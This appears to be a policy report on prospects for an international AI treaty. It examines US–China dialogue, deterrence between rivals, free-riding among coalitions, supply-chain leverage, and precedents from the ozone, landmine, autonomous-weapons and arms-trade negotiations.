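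Researchers have tried to identify where such talks could start. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. It finds considerable overlap, for example in concerns about the reliability of systems and whether people can understand how algorithms reach decisions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examines the risks of working together. Joint safety research can leak secrets or help a rival build more dangerous systems, but the paper identifies verification methods and shared protocols as comparatively suitable subjects. Both papers describe work that would make a treaty easier to negotiate, and neither argues against one.

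The Cold War offers an encouraging example. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, and in the 1960s the American participants tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. When President Johnson's government made this case at a summit in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences. It is hard to prove how much the scientists contributed, but Soviet officials did eventually accept an argument that the scientists had been making for years.

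The example does not show that informal talks have to come first. Governments opened formal negotiations on a nuclear test ban in 1958, a year after the first Pugwash conference, and the two kinds of talks then continued in parallel. Chinese and Western scientists have held a similar series of meetings on AI safety since 2023, so informal talks on AI have already begun.

Distrust between the United States and China is one obstacle, and postponing formal talks would be sensible if it were the main one and official negotiations would make it worse. But distrust does not explain why Trump refuses guardrails on American developers or why China has proposed no limits on Chinese ones, and scientists who trust each other cannot overcome a government's lack of interest. A negotiating mandate with fixed sessions at least obliges someone to call the next meeting, whereas informal contacts between officials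 are easy to drop. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and had not held a second round when the Biden administration left office eight months later.

People who want to build trust before negotiations begin could name the results they are waiting for, such as a successful exchange of incident reports or a joint test of a model. Otherwise, a government that does not want a treaty can keep saying that the time is not yet right.

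### Deterrence instead of agreement

Rivals might also restrain each other without agreeing on anything. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Schmidt is a former head of Google. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper was published and is now chief AI officer at Meta.

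Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the assumption that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could dominate all the others. A rival that saw such a project nearing success would therefore try to wreck it, whether it feared American or Chinese domination or a system that nobody could control. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Each side knows this, which should deter both from openly racing to superintelligence. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading powers.

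They are sceptical of a treaty that would halt development, and expect states to break their promises unless the parties can verify compliance and credibly threaten force. Armed forces want some of the abilities that such a treaty would prohibit, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Deterrence could make a treaty unnecessary if four conditions were met at once. Each government would have to know how close its rival was to the point of no return. Each would also have to be able to stop the rival's project in time, even if the work was spread over many sites. Both would have to agree, at least tacitly, on what would provoke an attack. And a government whose data centre was attacked would have to accept the loss without starting a war.

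In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the information that deterrence requires. Governments can count chips and watch data centres from space, but an advance in training methods may leave no visible trace. A government could then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Nuclear deterrence needed less of this information because it threatened retaliation after an attack that everybody would notice. A government that relies on sabotaging an AI project has to act before the danger is visible, based on what its spies think is happening.

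Wang has since become more outspoken about the danger. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This fits the 2025 paper, which treats such a runaway process as one of the main things to deter. It also makes a mistake more serious, since deterrence would have to work every time.

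Deterrence and a treaty overlap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that rivals make clear to each other how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections to prevent false alarms. Governments would have to discuss these measures, and it would be safer to put what they agreed in writing. MIRI's draft treaty, in turn, ultimately relies on force against states that defy it. The Cold War powers also combined the two, using the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to make deterrence more stable.

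### What waiting could cost

Treaty advocates worry most about time. The nuclear ban treaty took eight years and three months from the joint statement of October 2012 to its entry into force. An AI treaty that started from the September 2026 call and moved at the same speed would take effect at the end of 2034, or at the end of 2037 if governments first waited three years for the technology to settle. Negotiators might work much faster in a crisis, but they would be rushing to write rules for systems that had already caused it.

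Opponents can fairly answer that an early treaty without the United States and China would not use that time well. They can also argue that companies and governments may do less at home if they expect a treaty to solve the problem. That would be a serious loss if no treaty were concluded, although the White House accord and California's law could both continue during negotiations.

Opening talks is also a much smaller step than joining a treaty, since a state that takes part can still refuse the result. If the thresholds are not ready, or the two powers do not yet trust each other, that is a good reason not to conclude a treaty in 2027 but a weaker reason not to start discussing one. The Trump administration's objection to global control applies to both the talks and the treaty, and better measurements or friendlier meetings between scientists would probably not remove it.

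## Can a treaty work if the leading AI powers stay out at first?

If other states concluded a treaty on advanced AI, the United States and China could carry on as before. Each of the other states would also have a reason to stay out, since it would benefit from the others' restraint without bearing the burden itself. Economists call this free riding and have studied it mostly in environmental treaties.

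No international authority can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett analysed such treaties with two mathematical models. He concluded from both that when many countries share an environmental resource, a treaty can achieve little more than having no treaty would.

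### A coalition of twenty states

Suppose twenty identical states could each restrain their AI developers. Restraint costs a state 3.5 in lost income, but it makes a disaster a little less likely, which is worth 1 to every state, including the one that acts. If all twenty took part, each would come out 16.5 ahead. But a state acting alone would lose 3.5 for a benefit of 1, so no state would restrain its developers on its own.

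Three states acting together would still lose, since each would gain 3 and give up 3.5. Four would each come out 0.5 ahead. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then lose by acting and would stop too. A fifth state already gets a benefit of 4 without contributing. If it joined, its benefit would rise to 5, but it would have to give up 3.5, leaving it with only 1.5. It therefore stays out, as do the other fifteen. Together the twenty states gain 66, a fifth of the 330 they would have gained if all had joined.

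Higher stakes make this worse. If each state's restraint were worth 2 to everyone, two states would be enough to make a coalition worthwhile, so only two would join, and they would achieve a tenth of the possible gain. In the 1999 article *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls it an "important yet depressing result" that cooperation is often harder when it would bring more. Only severe penalties would then deter free riding, and governments often don't carry them out because they suffer from them too.

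Now suppose members also give each other benefits that outsiders cannot have, such as easier trade or access to chips, and each member gains 0.25 from every other member. The table shows the payoff to a state deciding whether to join.

| States already in | Stays out | Joins, no trade benefit | Joins, with trade benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
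| 11 | 11 | 8.5 | 11.25 |
| 19 | 19 | 16.5 | 21.25 |

An outsider gets nothing in the first row because three states at best break even and so would not bother. A state neither gains nor loses by joining a coalition of ten. Once more than ten have joined, each remaining state gains by joining, and later joiners gain more, so all twenty eventually join. Barrett describes participation in such a treaty as close to a coordination game, in which each state wants to join if enough others do.

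The main difficulty is getting past ten members. A coalition of seven would shrink to four, because each of the seven would do better outside. Negotiators can avoid this with an entry-into-force condition. If the treaty takes effect only when twelve states have ratified it, no state bears the burden of membership while waiting, and each of the twelve then receives a payoff of 11.25, compared with 11 if it left. The agreement proposed by the Conjecture and ControlAI researchers sets GDP and population thresholds for much the same reason.

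### What the example leaves out

The example ignores the fact that real states differ in size and that two of them have most of the frontier developers. More seriously, it assumes that each state's restraint removes part of the danger regardless of what the others do. That describes ozone depletion fairly well, but a single state outside the treaty might cause the whole harm if it built an uncontrollable superintelligence.

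If the two leading powers stay out and this makes restraint by the other eighteen worthless, each member gets only the trade benefit from its seventeen partners, 4.25, less the cost of 3.5. That net gain of 0.75 is enough to hold the coalition together, so the treaty could last for years as a trading bloc without making its members any safer. With fewer than sixteen members, the trade benefit would not exceed the cost.

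Free riding is also less tempting here, because the last holdout cannot enjoy safety that others provide. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume, based on surveys of researchers, that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would ruin both sides. If both governments fear catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If neither does, both race. If their fear falls between these levels, both may prefer a joint pause but need assurance that the other will keep to it. In a less reassuring outcome of the model, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

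In this model, racing is most tempting when the two rivals are nearly level, as the United States and China roughly are if the American lead is only six months. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Other states might reduce that advantage by promising not to trade with the winner, although a country that controlled a superintelligence might not need the trade. Roussel and colleagues leave out such third parties on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated in few places. Barrett had warned against assuming only two players in problems of this type, so neither model fits a coalition of middle powers facing the two leading powers very well.

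### How the ozone treaties gained members

The most successful treaty of this kind, the Montreal Protocol, deals with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. Governments responded slowly. The Vienna Convention, which they adopted on 22 March 1985, provided for research, exchange of information and unspecified "measures", but did not limit any chemical. Shortly afterwards, the British Antarctic Survey presented evidence of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, according to an OECD study of the protocol's trade rules.

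Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirty months after the convention and before the convention had taken effect. According to the WTO, the convention took effect in September 1988. The protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later changes lowered the limit to zero from 1996.

Its Article 4 deals with states that stay out. In its amended form, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) includes the following rules:

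- From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 exports to them.
- They were to list products that contain these chemicals and stop importing them from non-parties, unless they had objected to the list.
- They had to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals.
- They could exempt a non-party that met all the protocol's limits and submitted data to prove it.

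As more countries joined the protocol, outsiders had fewer customers. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which countries had little choice but to join. The protocol worked like the example with twenty states, except that it punished outsiders as well as rewarding members.

Barrett explains why countries outside the Montreal Protocol believed its threat to restrict trade, and his explanation is useful for AI. If members had only cut production, factories would have moved to countries outside the treaty. An import ban prevented that, so members had their own reasons to enforce it. Brack, who wrote a book on the protocol's trade rules, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the rules' main purpose, with some thinking it was to increase participation and others to stop industry from moving. When Russia threatened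 in the 1990s not to comply, the other parties signaled that they would restrict trade, and that was enough.

The protocol also had an unusual condition for entry into force. It would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together they represented two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Governments with a little over a third of consumption could therefore have blocked it, but the condition also meant that nobody had to cut production while most of the market was still free to expand. A similar condition for AI, based on shares of computing power, would give the United States a veto, because American companies own well over a third. A coalition that wants to start without the United States has to base its condition on something else, such as population or GDP.

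The ozone precedent's main weakness is that the leading power was inside from the start. The United States was among the largest producers and consumers of CFCs, had banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and pressed for strong limits. The important outsiders were China and India, which consumed little but expected to consume much more. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to pay developing countries' compliance costs. Barrett thinks these payments also made it fair to threaten sanctions, since a poor country that saw little benefit in protecting the ozone layer was not really free riding. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade rules and money can bring in latecomers, but only weak evidence that they would work on a reluctant leader.

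A later amendment comes closer to doing that. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and they again restricted trade with outsiders. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* points out that the amendment won strong bipartisan support in a divided US Senate. But American companies already made substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons and wanted to sell them abroad, whereas frontier developers have no substitute for frontier AI to sell.

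### What the Mine Ban Treaty did without the major powers

Negotiators went ahead without the major powers on the Mine Ban Treaty and, twenty years later, on the nuclear ban. UN talks on landmines had produced only modest limits by the mid-1990s. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference of 50 states in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the plan relied on campaign groups, a coalition of small and middle powers, and a decision to avoid the UN's disarmament bodies.

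In October 1996, Canada invited countries to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 1997, before a text existed or anyone had agreed to negotiate one. Delegates finished the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, eleven months after the invitation, and 122 countries signed it that December. The treaty needed ratification by any forty states, and it took effect on 1 March 1999.

The United States helped negotiate the treaty but refused to join, arguing that it still needed mines in Korea. It had asked for an exception in the final talks, but the other delegations would not grant one. *Authority in the Breach?* (Bower, 2011) lists China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran among the other absentees, and calls the result a "non-hegemonic treaty".

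Several of these governments nevertheless changed what they did, or at least did less than the law allowed. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States, while outside the treaty, used banned mines once, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and sent none abroad until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It also spent more than any other country on clearing mines. The Stimson Center (2022) found that most of the 32 states then outside the treaty neither used nor produced mines.

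It is hard to know how much of this the treaty caused. The US Congress had already stopped exports in 1992, four years before Axworthy's invitation, and many of the 32 had little use for mines. Still, American restraint lasted through several changes of president and two long wars, which seems more than chance. The treaty's effect on its own members is clearer. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

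The restraint broke down when a major war began in Europe. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland followed early in 2026, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the other parties said it had no right to do. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographical limits on American use of mines.

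Three countries joined over roughly the same period, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts the number of parties at 162. Few states withdrew, but they were the ones most exposed to an outsider that ignored the ban. Leaving was easy because the treaty has no trade penalties and requires only six months' notice from a member at peace.

Members of an AI treaty would feel this kind of exposure from the first day, since they would watch American and Chinese systems improve while their own developers held back. But most of them would gain less by leaving, because a country like Lithuania can make its own landmines but could not build a superintelligence. Countries with serious AI industries of their own, such as France, Japan and the United Kingdom, would be more likely to leave.

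Governments may also be less willing to sign a treaty when the great powers lose interest. At two summits on military AI, in 2023 and 2024, about sixty countries endorsed each final document. At the third, in Spain early in 2026, only 35 did, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, think that governments unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. They would still like middle powers to continue the summits, because middle powers started them. The summit documents were not binding, and governments may be even more hesitant to sign a treaty that is.

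### Who holds what in the AI supply chain

A coalition on AI could not rely on the kind of stigma that landmines carry, at least for now, because many people find frontier models useful. It would depend more on what its members could offer or withhold. The table compares the leading companies' locations with the signatories of two initiatives from late 2026: the September call led by Norway and Finland, and the Paris declaration.

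| Layer | Main holders | Signed either text? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United States, China | No |
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia), China (Huawei) | No |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC), South Korea (Samsung) | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | No |
| Lithography and optics | Netherlands (ASML), Germany (Zeiss) | Yes |
| Wafers and chemicals | Japan, Europe | Japan and several European states |
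| Data centres | American and Chinese companies, partly abroad | Some hosts, such as the United Arab Emirates |
| Markets | United States, China, European Union, India, Japan | Japan and the European Commission's president |

The signatories' strongest leverage is in lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips require ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which use mirrors from Zeiss. This leverage is awkward to use against either China or the United States. The Netherlands has blocked exports of these machines to China since 2019, so it has only older models and spare parts left to withhold. The United States relies mainly on machines in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. A Dutch embargo would therefore hit Taiwan first, and the machines already installed would keep running as long as TSMC could maintain them.

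The United States also has some control over ASML's chipmaking machines. The company makes their light sources in California, and US export rules cover some chip equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. If the Dutch government tried to use ASML to pressure the United States, American officials could try to block the company's supply of parts.

Cutting the supply of high-bandwidth memory might work faster, because it would reduce the number of new AI processors within months. Every leading AI processor needs this memory, which consists of stacks of chips that feed it data, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. But South Korea is about the least likely country to try this, because it relies on American troops for its defence and has signed neither text.

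The gap among developers is wide and growing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Five American companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. Even Japan's national effort to build AI for robots, Noetra, will run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

### Which states could make joining pay

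The United States has by far the most influence over whether other countries join a treaty, because it can offer or refuse the advanced chips, cloud services and strongest models that most governments want. If it led a treaty, it could bring others in, as it did with the treaty to protect the ozone layer. While it stays out, it can use the same advantages to keep others from joining.

China can offer cheap open-weight models and help through its new AI organisation, WAICO, but it has not made either conditional on limits. A coalition of the European Union, Japan and South Korea could mainly offer its purchasing power. Public authorities in the EU alone spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services. Brookings suggests that these governments promise each other's AI suppliers a fixed share of such spending in areas like hospitals, railways and power grids. They would also share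 computing, with access in proportion to what each contributes. The proposal is meant to avoid dependence on the two powers, but a treaty could reserve the same benefits for its members, giving them roughly the 0.25 benefit in the example.

Barrett's account of the ozone rules suggests that a trade penalty is credible only if imposing it does not hurt the members too much. A ban on importing AI services would not meet that condition. Controls on exporting chips and chip-making equipment are more credible, because they make it harder for developers to move training abroad when members limit it at home. Scher and colleagues' measures against non-members begin with these controls. The controls would still reduce members' export sales, since China alone accounted for about a third of equipment maker ASML's sales in 2024.

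Trade penalties also raise a question of fairness. Barrett warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility. The Trump administration does not see itself as free riding on other countries' caution, and it would treat a penalty as an attack on American industry.

An exemption like the ozone protocol's, for outsiders who comply, might soften this. A government that refuses on principle to join a global scheme could keep its access to equipment by observing the same limits under its own law and submitting data to show that it does. For an administration that has rejected "globalist" control so strongly, that may be the only acceptable way to take part. The data would have to be convincing, and convincing data would be much harder to produce for AI training than for tonnes of CFCs.

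### What retaliation they would face

Even a cautious coalition would probably provoke Washington. Brookings expects the United States could attach conditions to licences for advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its military alliances to discourage participation, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. Governments saw on a small scale what losing access means in June 2026, when an American order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

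Pressure over membership may have begun already. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft warned that support for Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain grouping, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter had been sent. The obvious target was WAICO, but the wording could equally apply to a middle-power treaty. Japan, South Korea and the EU, the three partners a coalition most needs, all belong to Pax Silica, so they would be the first to have to choose between it and the treaty.

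China could retaliate too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which chip equipment and electronics makers need, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them during its trade dispute with the United States.

In the example with twenty states, retaliation that leaves each member worse off by 1 raises the tipping point from ten members to fourteen. If the loss is more than 2.25, the trade benefit is too small to make joining worthwhile, even for the last state left outside. A great power could get the same result with less retaliation by punishing only the first few states to sign, since the rest would be watching.

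Members could protect themselves by agreeing that no obligations begin until enough of them have ratified. They could also start with purchasing agreements and shared testing, which give Washington less excuse to retaliate, and add export controls once the group was large enough to withstand retaliation. The Airbus consortium and the ozone treaties both grew in roughly this way, from a core of members that stood to gain immediately. But the ozone parties took several years to bring in China and India, and American and Chinese developers would keep improving their models during a similar wait.

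## Does a consensus rule prevent negotiations from starting?

If one government uses a consensus rule to keep talks on advanced AI from starting, the others can move to a forum that decides by vote. But the objecting state may not join them, and some treaties would achieve little without it.

The closest precedent in AI is the campaign for rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Most governments want to negotiate such rules, yet after thirteen years of talks they have no mandate to write a binding treaty.

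### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties and five protocols. The parties decide by consensus. In 2013 they agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, and have kept it going since.

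The group's instructions changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had hoped for a mandate to negotiate a treaty and called this one ambiguous. In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This allowed the experts to draft text that might end up in a treaty, while the United States and Russia could still say that the parties had not agreed to one.

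The experts worked on a single draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), on the understanding that no part had reached consensus until the whole text had. Negotiators often use this rule because it lets them trade a concession in one paragraph for a gain in another. It also lets any state reopen any paragraph until the last day. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the text as "significantly watered down". The Washington Post reported that American and Russian officials had removed several safeguards from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

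Russia also used the consensus rule to obstruct the meetings themselves. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted the role of observers, so the delegates met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

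Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty won a series of votes in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

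None of these resolutions included a mandate to negotiate. The sponsors could probably have won a vote for such a mandate, but they kept referring the subject back to the CCW in Geneva, presumably because the main military powers belong to it and might not attend talks elsewhere.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty wanted the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a plan of this kind on 22 October. The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador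 who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Either plan would result in a protocol, which in the CCW means a binding treaty.

The day before the talks opened, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the talks over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The United States then proposed to spend five years discussing optional guidelines (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026).

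Jurist reported that by the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The count is generous, since a state that is open to negotiating may still oppose a particular mandate. A firmer number might be the 70 or more states that had signed joint statements in September saying they were willing to start negotiating a binding text (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026)). There were far fewer opponents, but under a consensus rule even one could block negotiations.

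*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of the detail is second-hand because the delegates met behind closed doors. The account agrees with NPR and Associated Press reports on the main events.

By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal. Some wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". A new draft on Friday afternoon used the term "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols.

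Supporters then made concessions through the night to keep Russia and the United States on board. They went back to proposing a plain protocol, then accepted an instrument, presumably a protocol, that would mix binding and non-binding provisions. Later they dropped the presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer committed states to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the chair had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The delegates reached a deal an hour later.

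Russia's head of delegation had reportedly told the others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no argument in the room could have won his agreement. According to Jurist, Russia's stated position was that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. It is hard to know whether it would have blocked the two o'clock text alone, because Russia's refusal meant it did not have to decide.

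Sources differ more in how they judge the outcome than in how they describe it. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a press release from Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, calling the outcome "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate" negotiating mandate.

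### What states can do with "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

The conference gave the Group of Governmental Experts two more years. Its task is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and both camps can cite parts of that wording in their favor.

| Wording | What treaty supporters obtained | What opponents kept |
|---|---|---|
| "elaborate" | A task of drafting a text, beyond discussing the subject | No admission that negotiations have begun |
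| "by consensus" | Russia and the United States still in the talks | A veto for each of the 128 parties |
| "an instrument" | One document, where the 2023 mandate asked only for elements | No commitment to a binding protocol |
| 2027 and 2028 | An end date about three years earlier than under the US proposal | The option of refusing a result, or agreeing only to more talks |

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still produce a binding treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee negotiated a binding treaty. That resolution named a convention, which is a treaty, whereas an "instrument" may be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a mixture. In Geneva the supporters gave up "protocol" before they gave up "negotiate", so the text no longer specified a treaty even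 while it contained the stronger verb.

The missing reference to prohibitions and restrictions probably matters more than the mandate's verb. The group may still propose a ban, for example on weapons that target people without human control, but a state that wants only a restatement of existing law can now reply that the mandate does not require one.

The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form to the parties, who must again decide by consensus. If they choose a protocol, it will take effect six months after twenty states accept it. If Russia or the United States refuses a protocol, the parties could settle for guidelines. But supporters of a treaty can veto a weaker outcome too, so the talks could also end in 2028 without any agreement. In 2011, about fifty states rejected a US-backed CCW protocol that would have allowed some cluster munitions, mostly because they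 had already joined a treaty banning these weapons and thought a weaker text would undermine it.

Supporters don't have to wait for that, because a group of states could ask the General Assembly for a mandate in 2027. Beate Meinl-Reisinger, the Austrian foreign minister, said in September that her country was ready to work with all states willing to negotiate, and Belgium warned before the conference that failure would damage confidence in the CCW. The October vote, in which 163 states voted in favour, is not a safe guide to the result because the text left the subject with the CCW. If only the 98 states on the campaigners' list voted yes, they would have a two-thirds majority as long as no more than 49 voted no. By comparison, only 35 states voted against the nuclear ban mandate in 2016.

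### Thirty years without a treaty on fissile material

The 65-member Conference on Disarmament has had a much better mandate than the CCW's but has done less with it. In 1993 the General Assembly called, without a vote, for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, meaning the enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. On 24 March 1995 the Conference agreed to set up a committee to negotiate one. Members call this decision the Shannon mandate, after the Canadian ambassador who brokered it. It specifies a treaty, the activity to ban, and effective international verification. It leaves only one large question open, which is whether the treaty should also cover the material that states already have.

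The committee did not start work until August 1998, and the year's session ended a few weeks later. The Conference on Disarmament has to agree on a programme of work by consensus every year, so one member can block negotiations for that year even when a mandate already exists. For much of the next decade, China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused. In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme that included fissile material. Pakistan then blocked the decisions needed to carry it out, and it has opposed negotiations on these terms ever since.

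Pakistan has a substantial reason to object, because a ban on new production of fissile material would freeze its stock below India's. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers also allowed India to buy fuel abroad for its power stations, which left more of India's own uranium free for weapons. Pakistan therefore wants negotiations to cover existing stocks. The consensus rule let it block the talks simply by continuing to refuse. Otherwise it would have had to make its case to a majority, and might have won something in return for taking part.

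The General Assembly set up two groups to study a fissile material treaty in the 2010s, but gave neither the power to negotiate. The other members probably haven't moved the talks to another forum because the treaty would place new limits on only a few states. Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have already promised, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to make fissile material for them. A ban that Pakistan, India and China had not joined would change little, and changing the forum would not persuade them to join. The consensus rule has kept the talks from starting, but some of the states that rely on it would also have stayed out of a treaty negotiated without it. The deadlock also suits any other member that dislikes the treaty, since that member can let Pakistan object and avoid objecting itself.

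A limit on training frontier AI is closer to this case than to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Dozens of countries could buy or build an autonomous drone, so a treaty without the great powers would still restrict many armies. Only a few countries could far exceed the training limits in MIRI's draft treaty, so a treaty without them would restrict little.

### How the Arms Trade Treaty got past three vetoes

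The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In 2006, the United States cast the only vote against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on it. In 2009, the Obama administration offered its support on the condition that the negotiating conference work by consensus. The sponsors accepted, and the Assembly scheduled the conference for July 2012.

That conference failed when the United States, backed by Russia and others, asked for more time. The Assembly then called a final conference for 18 to 28 March 2013, again under a consensus rule, and asked the conference's president to report back as soon as possible afterwards. On the last day, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. Mexico argued that the UN had no fixed definition of consensus and proposed adopting the treaty anyway, but Russia opposed this. Kenya and other sponsors then took the same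 text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April, five days after the conference ended, by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

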